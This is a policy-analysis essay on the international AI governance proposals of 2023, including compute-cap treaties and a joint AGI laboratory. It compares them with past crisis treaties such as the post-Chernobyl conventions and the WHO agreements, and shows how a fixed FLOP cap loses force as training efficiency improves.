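# The unadopted 2023 proposals for international AI institutions as drafts for a future crisis

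## What was proposed in 2023 and what governments did instead

In 2023 researchers, campaigners and AI companies published proposals for international institutions to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some wanted an agency with the power to inspect AI developers, much as an international agency already inspects nuclear plants. Others wanted a treaty against the largest AI systems, or a single laboratory under many governments with the sole right to build them. Governments adopted none of these plans, and advocates wrote new ones in 2025 and 2026. The plans are still of practical interest because of the possibility of what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto governments' agendas. Ministers who have to act within weeks of a disaster may well use an existing plan, so it matters what the plan contains and how finished it is.

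### The opening in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals that followed, credits the launch with an "unprecedented wave of policy responses". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dozens of prominent AI scientists and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies signed it. Eight days later the British government announced that it would host the first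 global summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park in November.

By late summer 2023, the UN Secretary-General, the BRICS group of emerging economies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all called for international governance of AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) listed these calls and added that the people making them seemed to have "only nascent ideas" about which arrangements would be feasible.

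Political scientists call a period like this a policy window, a short time when a problem, an available solution and political will coincide, so that a measure can pass that normally could not. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), a re-post of a report first published in October 2023, a few weeks before the summit, described the moment in similar terms. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, thought that AI had become powerful enough to alarm people but was still too weak to threaten human survival. Only a few companies could build the leading systems, and the necessary hardware was expensive and concentrated in a few places. He expected these conditions to pass quickly. He also cited polls in which 78 per cent of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 82 per cent of Americans preferred to slow AI development. ControlAI had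 commissioned the British poll, and the American figure came from the AI Policy Institute, which also argues for regulation. Such answers are weak evidence of how much voters would give up to get the policy.

Scholefield and her co-authors collect three reasons from the literature for regulating AI internationally instead of leaving each country to regulate its own companies. The supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders, so no country can check compliance alone. The harms also cross borders. And countries that fear falling behind each other may neglect safety unless they act together. Trager and colleagues illustrate the second reason with an example in which someone could use an AI system in one country to design a biological agent and release it in another. The second country's own AI law would do nothing to prevent this.

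### Computing power as the thing to limit

Most of the proposals are based on how much computing power (or compute) a developer uses to train a model. During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal settings by running very large amounts of data through it. Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second would need almost 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand of these chips, sharing the work perfectly, would need less than twelve days.

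A compute cap is a ban on training AI models with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). It appeals to would-be regulators because a cap somewhere near 10^24 FLOP would affect only developers who can gather hundreds or thousands of chips, not a university department or a small firm. Scholefield and colleagues add that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a regularity researchers call a scaling law, so a compute threshold can serve as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. Chips are also easier to find and count than ideas or data, because they are physical objects from a concentrated industry.

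The filter is rough because scaling laws are observed patterns that may not continue to hold. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed cap permits more capable models over time. The 2023 proposals for caps therefore provided for regular downward revision.

### The seven proposals

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post published on 22 May 2023, proposed international oversight of future AI systems far more capable than human experts in most fields. Three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would answer to an international authority with the power to inspect systems, require audits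 and restrict deployment. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could then write parts of the scheme into law. The founders called this "initial thinking" and gave no rules on membership, voting or funding. They also argued against trying to stop superintelligence, which they thought would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

In July Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, took a step back and asked which jobs an international body would have to do. Their eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They sorted the jobs into four "idealized models":

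- a commission to establish a shared scientific view of the risks and benefits, on the lines of the UN's climate panel;
- an organisation to set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance;
- a partnership between governments and companies to spread access to advanced AI;
- a joint research project on AI safety.

The 2023 proposals left open whether governments should create new bodies or adapt existing ones. They also described obstacles, including the risks that political interests could capture a scientific commission and that a standards body might never keep pace with the technology.

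In August, Trager and colleagues, including two Microsoft employees, developed one model further. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, that meet minimum standards of oversight. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. The precedents are the bodies that set common rules for aviation, shipping and the policing of money laundering. The plan covers only civilian AI because they expected military arms control to be slower and harder.

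The autumn proposals were more radical. In October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that one international laboratory should hold a monopoly on advanced AI, under a worldwide moratorium on everyone else's large training runs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Miotti's *Taking control*, from the same month, combined that laboratory with a global compute cap and a rule that developers of fairly large systems must first produce positive evidence of safety. Miotti also attacked the safety policies that AI companies had begun to write for themselves, objecting that they let a company keep building until a test shows danger, whereas a nuclear power operator has to show safety first.

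Two more proposals set out terms for a treaty. The first is the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a blueprint that Scholefield and colleagues credit to the campaigner Tolga Bilge. It combines compute thresholds with a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only the laboratory could work above a certain threshold, and not even the laboratory could pass a second, higher limit. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, similarly called for compute thresholds that fall over time, a shared safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance. The second proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), draws on TAISC, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Scholefield and colleagues name Akash Wasil as Miotti's co-author.

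| Proposal | Author | Month in 2023 | Institution or measure | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Governance of superintelligence* | OpenAI | May | Inspection authority on the pattern of the IAEA | Concept proposal |
| *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | Ho and colleagues | July | Four possible bodies, from a scientific commission to a standards organisation | Concept proposal |
| *International Governance of Civilian AI* | Trager and colleagues | August | Organisation that certifies states | Concept proposal |
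| *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Hausenloy and colleagues | October | One laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI | Concept proposal |
| *Taking control* | Miotti | October | MAGIC, a global compute cap and proof of safety before training | Concept proposal with a timetable |
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Bilge | By November | Compute thresholds and a joint laboratory | Treaty blueprint |
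| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | Miotti | November | Compute cap, with an agency to follow | Treaty text |

The authors' employers partly explain why some proposals are stricter than others. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft helped write the first three, and none of those contains a ban on building anything. Each of the other four does. Seven documents are too few to prove a pattern, but a government using these drafts would benefit from knowing that the milder ones came partly from companies that the stricter ones would have stopped.

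### Concept proposals and treaty texts

Five of the seven proposals are clearly concept proposals, meaning papers or posts that describe an institution without giving legal text. A treaty text, by contrast, is a draft in articles that states could sign or amend.

The MAGIC paper and Miotti's treaty both propose a worldwide ban on large training runs, but only the treaty words it as a clause that delegations could amend. The MAGIC paper, by Hausenloy and colleagues, puts its suggested limit in a footnote, and its abstract sets aside both the political feasibility of a moratorium and the rules for enforcing it. Under Article II of Miotti's treaty, each state would undertake to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. The clause covers both civilian and military systems. Striking out "possession"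 would let states keep the large models they already have, and striking out "military" would let armies go on training new ones. Article X provides for a yearly conference in Geneva to discuss changing the threshold.

Miotti offered his fourteen articles as a template, and they are still far from a finished treaty. Wherever the design became hard, he wrote a promise to negotiate. Article VI commits states only to good-faith talks about creating an international agency, and Article V treats independent inspection the same way. The drafting is also rough, with two paragraphs of Article VIII numbered 3 and a reference in Article XI to a "FLIP threshold".

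There is a case for stopping at the concept. Anyone who drafts clauses before knowing what kind of harm will lead states to negotiate may write rules for the wrong danger, and specific numbers go out of date faster than principles. Ho and colleagues, who described their models as a contribution to an early conversation, could fairly reply that in July 2023 nobody had agreed what the institution was for. But waiting leaves the drafting to governments in an emergency, when they have little time.

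### The timetable and the outcome

Miotti's *Taking control* proposed a timetable for an international treaty. One major country, most naturally the United States or the United Kingdom, would first impose a compute cap at home. It would also build what he called a "kill switch", consisting of a register of large training projects, a direct line to the companies running them, and regular drills in shutting a project down. It would then draft the treaty. A second summit would receive the text six months after the UK summit, and most of the major AI powers would have signed it within twelve months of the UK summit. From then on the parties would meet at least once a year. A table of recommendations in the same report gives a shorter deadline for the second summit, with the United Kingdom calling it within three months.

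Trager and colleagues would also have given states six months, starting from a global summit, to agree on the structure of the proposed organisation, leaving the standards themselves for later. Arms control has usually moved more slowly. START, the treaty that cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

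The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to keep meeting. Before the summit, Miotti had set criteria for judging it. An "adequate" result required participants to recognise a risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit further scaling, his word for building ever larger systems. An "excellent" result required concrete limits. The declaration contains no agreement to limit scaling, even in principle, so by his standard the summit fell short of adequate.

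Miotti's schedule called for the treaty to reach a second summit in May 2024 and be ready for signature that November. A second summit did meet in Seoul that May, but no treaty was up for discussion. Companies instead signed voluntary safety commitments, a kind of measure he had called inadequate. By November there was no treaty to sign. The schedule had already failed at its first step, because the treaty was supposed to grow out of a domestic compute cap that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom ever imposed.

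Governments mostly created institutes and reports. Scholefield and colleagues count AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. These bodies study and test AI models, though the British institute has cautioned that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. In January 2025 the British institute published the *International AI Safety Report*, with contributions from 33 countries, an effort similar to the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues had described. A third summit followed in France in February 2025.

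Governments did write compute thresholds into law, but with weaker consequences than the treaty drafters had in mind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which Miotti's treaty would have banned them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their developers. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have applied from 10^26 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it. Like the 2023 proposals, these measures rely on compute, but they use it to trigger duties such as reporting, and none of them forbids training a model because of its size.

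In 2024 the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, adopted a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit the size or capability of AI systems, and states have no other binding agreement that does. The other international initiatives that Scholefield and colleagues survey, including a G7 code of conduct, consist largely of voluntary commitments and broad principles.

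### Later drafts

Researchers continued to draft proposals after the political opportunity had passed. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty that states would sign in advance. Its main restriction, a pause in AI development, would apply only if a network of AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full treaty text of fifteen articles, published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the first article, which bans developing superintelligence, derives from the opening article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

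Appeals to governments continued. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported that more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and other experts had called during the opening week of the UN General Assembly that September for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. One signatory was Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, whom Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had thanked at the end of their May 2023 post.

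## How prepared texts have been used in past crises

Researchers who kept drafting proposals after 2023 were relying on a pattern that political scientists have studied since the 1980s. John Kingdon described it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on US health and transport policy. He thought that policy comes from three mostly independent processes. Officials come to see some condition as a problem because of a statistic, a complaint or a disaster. Specialists write, circulate, criticise and combine proposals, often for years before anybody in power asks for them. Elections, public mood and pressure groups change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when an alarming problem or a political change gives one of these proposals a chance of being adopted.

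Someone still has to connect a proposal to a problem, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time, reputation and sometimes money into a favourite proposal and attach it to whatever problem has just come up, so a solution is often older than the problem it solves. Policy windows close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, attention moves on, or the people who cared leave office. They also close when nobody has a workable proposal ready, which is the main argument for drafting early.

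In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland adds to the definition of a focusing event that it is fairly rare, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at about the same time, so officials cannot get ahead of the news. He found that the policy response varies greatly between disasters. In the United States, an organised community of scientists and engineers brought proposals on earthquakes to Congress, while hurricanes for a long time had no such community and led to less policy. When the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in March 1989, a bill was already waiting. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

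Both authors studied one country, where a majority in a legislature can bind everyone. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the opportunity for change has to arise in several countries at once, and the process has more steps. Specialists at an international body, or in a group of governments, first write a text. After the shock, a body with authority orders a negotiation and names a text to start from. Delegations then cut what a powerful state refuses to accept, and the states adopt what is left. Each state must still sign the treaty and usually ratify it, which may take years.

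### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

The two nuclear accident conventions of September 1986 followed this sequence closely, after two decades in which the same idea had not led to a general treaty. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the first attempt came in 1964, when the IAEA's General Conference asked its Board of Governors to promote agreements on emergency help between states. Experts wrote model provisions in 1965, and in 1967 the agency circulated several draft agreements as guidance. Member states concluded that a general treaty was not achievable, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of studies by nuclear lawyers.

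In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States later proposed a convention on nuclear accidents, but in February 1982 the Board asked only for an expert study. The experts expected a treaty to take a long time and recommended first writing advisory rules, which negotiators might later use as the basis for a binding agreement.

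The IAEA published two sets of these rules. The first, *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), covered who directs the foreign teams, who pays and who is liable when one country helps another. The experts meant it both as a model for agreements between neighbours and as terms that two governments could accept on the spot during an emergency. The second, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), covered warnings. Soviet experts took part in both groups.

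On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. On 21 May the IAEA's Board asked for two international agreements to be drafted urgently, with the two sets of guidelines in mind. Negotiators finished in four months. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that 94 government delegations in Vienna adopted both texts by consensus on 26 September and that 50 countries signed at once. The early-warning convention entered into force on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention the following February. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the early-warning convention, including four international organisations.

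The negotiators took much from the 1985 guidelines, including some of the wording. The guidelines said states should report an actual or possible release of radioactive material that has crossed or might cross a border and that "could be of radiological safety significance". The summary in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* has the same phrase with "for another State" added. The most important changes were that the convention made reporting a duty and extended it to any affected state, however distant, whereas the guidelines were optional and meant for neighbouring countries. When reporters asked what difference the convention would have made in April, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

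Delegations also left some proposals out of the convention. Several countries wanted it to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands wanted states to report every accident serious enough to need an emergency response outside the plant. The conference passed these proposals to the Board for later discussion. The convention lets states report weapons accidents voluntarily. The Austrian lawyer Berthold Moser, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA collection, called this a regrettable omission and attributed it to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their military sector. The five powers promised, however, outside the convention, to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour.

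The guidelines only partly explain the speed. Governments also gave up little by agreeing to report accidents and help on request. Accepting rules on how they ran their own reactors meant giving up more, and although the IAEA already had a large stock of technical safety standards, states did not adopt a convention on nuclear safety until 1994. Even then they accepted only what Norbert Pelzer, another contributor to the collection, calls an incentive convention, a mixture of binding and non-binding elements.

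### Iraq and the inspection protocol of 1997

Nobody had a replacement text ready when the next nuclear shock came. Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the terms of a 1972 model agreement for states without nuclear weapons. In 1991 inspectors discovered a nuclear weapons programme that the agency had missed, although some of the work took place in buildings next to those it was inspecting. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, puts most of the blame on the rules. These essentially confined inspectors to certain points in the facilities that Iraq had declared, so they could learn little about anything else in the country.

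The IAEA started with changes it could make under its existing powers. In 1992, for instance, its Board changed what states must tell the agency about the design of their facilities, and when. Larger changes needed new legal authority. The agency's staff spent years on legal analysis and field trials, produced a discussion draft in November 1995 and sent a formal draft to the Board in mid-1996. A committee of some 70 member states worked on it from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

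*Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a paper from the Brookhaven National Laboratory, attributes the short negotiation to the "relatively complete draft" from which it started. This supports drafting early, though the draft came five years after the shock. Political interest lasted that long partly because new concerns arose, and Rosenthal and colleagues mention worries about North Korea's nuclear activities in the same years. They also credit firm support from the top of the US government, the technical work of the agency's staff, and the nuclear powers' willingness to accept at least some of the new measures themselves. Iraq had just lost a war and was in no position to obstruct.

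The protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, and lets them take environmental samples (such as swabs, which can reveal traces of nuclear work) outside declared facilities. Here too, reaching agreement required concessions. The agency had proposed to receive and verify reports on both imports and exports of nuclear equipment. The final text requires reports only on exports, with no systematic checking, and its lists leave out "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Because the protocol is a model, each state decides whether to conclude one. According to the IAEA, protocols were in force with 141 states and Euratom, the European nuclear community, by the end of March 2023. In 2009 Iran was among six states with more than one nuclear facility that had not adopted a protocol.

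### SARS and the health regulations

The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on the spread of disease between countries. In the early 1990s the 1969 version was still in force, and it required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In May 1995 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, asked for a revision. A 1998 draft would have replaced the list of diseases with a list of syndromes, sets of symptoms that doctors could report before they had a diagnosis. WHO tested this in about twenty countries, found that it did not work well enough for binding rules, and dropped it. By 2002 the revision had been under way for seven years, and no government was pressing to finish it.

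Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. It was not a listed disease, so the regulations did not require China to report it, and the Chinese authorities withheld much of what they knew. WHO issued a global alert in March 2003. The disease infected more than 8,000 people and killed nearly 800. In May 2003 the Assembly set up a working group of governments to finish the revision. WHO circulated a full draft in January 2004, and the Assembly adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005. They entered into force in June 2007.

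The long preparation mattered mainly for the ideas it produced. WHO staff had already concluded that a duty to report should depend on how dangerous an event is, not on which disease is involved, and that WHO should be able to act on unofficial reports when a government stays silent. SARS made both ideas much easier to defend. The regulations now oblige states to assess any unusual health event against a short set of questions and to notify WHO if it may be an international emergency. States resisted giving WHO the power to inspect or the power to punish, and it has neither power.

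### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 was a far larger shock, but the treaty that followed took much longer. WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020. The World Health Assembly did not decide to negotiate a new agreement until December 2021, and negotiators did not have a full first draft until February 2023. They missed their deadline of May 2024. The Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, five years and four months after the emergency began. The United States had left the talks by then.

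States still cannot join the Pandemic Agreement. They had postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs and what they receive in return, such as vaccines. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is adopted, according to *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit* (2026), a WHO statement reposted by Africa Global Village. Negotiators missed the Assembly of May 2026 as well and asked for another year. The dispute is about money and trust. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit*, richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, which would leave poorer countries sharing data with no guarantee of getting the resulting medicines. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS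 negotiations* (2026), written for the Third World Network, a group that argues for developing countries, reported that after the September round governments were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". In November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May* (2026) gave the Assembly of May 2027 as the new target.

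A comparison within the same crisis suggests that the lack of a prepared text was one reason the pandemic agreement was delayed. After COVID-19, governments also negotiated amendments to the International Health Regulations. They had an existing text to change, began in late 2022 with some 300 proposed amendments, and adopted a package on 1 June 2024, which entered into force for most states in September 2025. But the amendments also dealt with easier questions, and negotiators of the pandemic agreement still disagreed over benefit-sharing even though they had a partial model in WHO's 2011 framework for sharing influenza viruses and vaccines. A prepared text saves drafting time, but it helps less when states disagree about who should pay.

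### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments had both a shock and a detailed plan, but still reached no agreement. The United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by a group of American officials and scientists and published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The group did not believe that inspection alone could catch cheating if nations kept the dangerous plants in their own hands.

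Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of this plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added that the authority must be able to punish violators without a veto by any permanent member of the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss control.

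The two sides disagreed about who would have to trust the other first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Better drafting could not have removed this problem. In December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council did not adopt it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Historians still dispute whether either side's offer was serious.

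In Kingdon's terms, the problem was recognised and a solution had been worked out, but the political conditions for adopting it were missing. The idea of an atomic agency survived, and in 1957 states founded the IAEA, with inspection powers but no monopoly over dangerous plants.

| Case | Shock | Text available when the shock came | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions | Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two sets of IAEA guidelines | Adopted after 5 months |
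| IAEA inspection protocol | Discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, 1991 | None; the IAEA wrote one by 1996 | Approved after about 6 years |
| International Health Regulations | SARS, global alert in March 2003 | Unfinished revision, begun in 1995 | Adopted after about 2 years |
| Pandemic Agreement | COVID-19, January 2020 | None, apart from a framework for influenza | Adopted after more than 5 years; annex unfinished in November 2026 |
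| Baruch Plan | Atomic bombings, August 1945 | None; a detailed plan followed by June 1946 | No agreement |

The order of the three cases with the shortest delays suggests that preparation speeds up negotiation, but does not prove it. The cases also differ in how much governments had to commit to, and the quickest negotiation involved the smallest commitments. There is no way to know how long the 1986 negotiation would have taken without the guidelines.

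### Five tests of a usable draft

The cases support some practical criteria for judging a draft before a crisis, and these criteria apply to the 2023 AI proposals as well as to later ones.

1. It has operative text, meaning clauses that state who must do what. The nuclear guidelines used "should" where a treaty uses "shall", but negotiators could still lift a definition out of them. The Baruch Plan was detailed about principles and never reached agreed articles, although this was not what killed it.

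2. Its numbers and lists still mean what they meant when the drafters chose them. A list of three diseases was a reasonable summary of international danger at one time and irrelevant to SARS. The experts who wrote the 1985 nuclear guidelines seem to have seen the difficulty, since they advised against setting the reporting threshold by a single reference accident and preferred a range of them. A draft that depends on a figure needs a way to change that figure without a new treaty.

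3. Other parties can check compliance. Iraq had accepted inspections and cheated where the inspectors had no right to look. The early-warning convention has no inspectors, but fallout gives a silent government away: workers at a Swedish power station noticed the radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow had announced anything. Most dangerous activities leave no such trace abroad, so a draft usually has to say who looks, where, and with what right of entry.

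4. A government or international body is ready to table it. In 1986 and in 1996 the IAEA had a governing board that could order a negotiation, and staff who could prepare the papers. In 1982 three governments were ready to sponsor a convention and the Board still chose a study, so a sponsor is not enough by itself. Baruch had the backing of the most powerful state in the world, and that was part of the trouble, because the plan came from the one party that already had the weapon.

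5. Its remedy fits the harm that occurred. European governments in 1986 were angry that nobody had warned them, and the text on the shelf was about warnings. Three Mile Island was a serious accident that did little harm across any border, and it led to advice. For AI the same test would count against a limit on training new models if the disaster came from the misuse of an old one.

A draft could pass all five tests and still not be adopted, because the tests cover the text and its sponsors, not the interests of the states that must sign it. The Baruch Plan, for example, would do fairly well on several of the tests, but it was never adopted.

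### Whether drafts fit only the last crisis

People have long complained that planners prepare for the last disaster. If this is true of treaties, a prepared draft may do harm, because ministers in a hurry will use it whether or not it fits. In Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs look for problems to which they can attach a solution they already favour, which makes the worry more serious.

The inspection system of 1972 is good evidence for the complaint. It mainly addressed the risk that a state might divert material from facilities that inspectors already knew about, and it did that well, but Iraq worked at sites it had not declared. For nineteen years the agency had a detailed, carefully negotiated text aimed at one way of cheating, which may have made governments less curious about others. The old health regulations had a similar weakness, since they protected countries against the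 epidemics of an earlier age.

Chernobyl supports the complaint less. The guidelines grew out of an accident at an American plant, and the experts who wrote them were thinking about reactors near a border. Chernobyl contaminated countries that were nowhere near it, but the guidelines' definition was based on whether a release might cross an international boundary, so it still worked when the boundary was a thousand kilometres away. Negotiators had to extend the right to a warning to more countries, which they could do in a few weeks. The text did not address the reactor's dangerous design, which Moser considered a major cause of the disaster. In that respect ministers did take what was available, and reactor safety had to wait eight years.

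The revision of the health regulations also suggests that a draft is more likely to remain usable when circumstances change if its trigger describes the harm instead of listing known causes. The drafters had seen cholera return to Latin America in 1991 and a plague scare in India in 1994. Rather than write a longer list of diseases, they tried using syndromes, which failed in practice, and then moved to a general test of how serious and unusual an event is. That test covered SARS, a disease nobody had foreseen.

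The drawback of a general trigger is that it leaves room for argument when a decision is urgent. In January 2020 the committee that advises WHO on emergencies met over two days to consider the new coronavirus and could not agree whether it met the definition of an international emergency. WHO declared the emergency a week later. A trigger based on a fixed number or a named disease would have avoided that discussion, but only if the drafters had chosen the right number or disease.

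## The compute cap and how its numbers have aged

The compute cap is the easiest part of the 2023 drafts to copy into a new agreement, because it is a short prohibition and a number. A government in a hurry would probably copy the number too. But the number dates from the year OpenAI released GPT-4, and developers have since learned to do much more with the same amount of computing.

### The numbers in the drafts

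Miotti's treaty sets a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, and states would allow but regulate systems between the two. The MAGIC paper also suggests a cap of 10^24, and Bilge's treaty blueprint uses 10^23. The version of Miotti's text re-posted in September 2025, almost two years after the first, still uses 10^24.

The MIRI draft of 2025 keeps 10^24 FLOP as the limit for training new models and adds three more figures. States would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its first large body of data, would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be kept in a registered facility.

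| Text | Cap on training | Other thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP |
| MAGIC paper (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | Joint laboratory exempt |
| Bilge's blueprint (2023) | 10^23 FLOP | A second, higher limit that binds the joint laboratory |
| MIRI draft (2025) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP for post-training, reporting from 10^22 FLOP, registration above 16 H100-equivalents |

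The MIRI draft (Scher et al.) sets its chip limit to fit its training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the cap of 10^24 FLOP in two years. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore evade the reporting rule quite easily but could break the cap only slowly. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect very few private owners.

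They call all these figures best guesses. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they preferred to err on the low side. They would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they used FLOP as a substitute, which a developer can estimate in advance.

They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for a numerical cap. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Kilotons measure the explosion, so the limit means the same thing whatever the bomb's design. The meaning of a compute cap changes over time, because FLOP measure the input to training and the same input produces more capable models each year. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another of their precedents, is a closer match. It limited the displacement of warships,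 and naval architects responded by fitting more fighting power into the permitted tonnage.

### How a fixed cap weakens

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor *a* every year. A model that took C FLOP at the start would take C/*a* after one year, C/*a*² after two, and C/*a*^T after T years. Read in the other direction, a developer who may use C FLOP in year T can build a model that would originally have needed

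C × *a*^T FLOP.

The legal limit stays at C while its effective level rises. To hold the effective level constant, the parties would have to lower the legal limit to C/*a*^T. With C = 10^24 FLOP, three possible rates give these results:

| Yearly improvement (*a*) | Effective cap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Legal limit needed in year 3 to offset this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
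| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

Miotti published his treaty in November 2023, roughly three years ago. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, twenty times the Moratorium Threshold. If training efficiency has improved threefold a year since the treaty, a developer could now train a model as good as GPT-4 without breaking the cap. If it has improved sixfold a year, the developer could match a 2023 model trained with about ten times GPT-4's compute.

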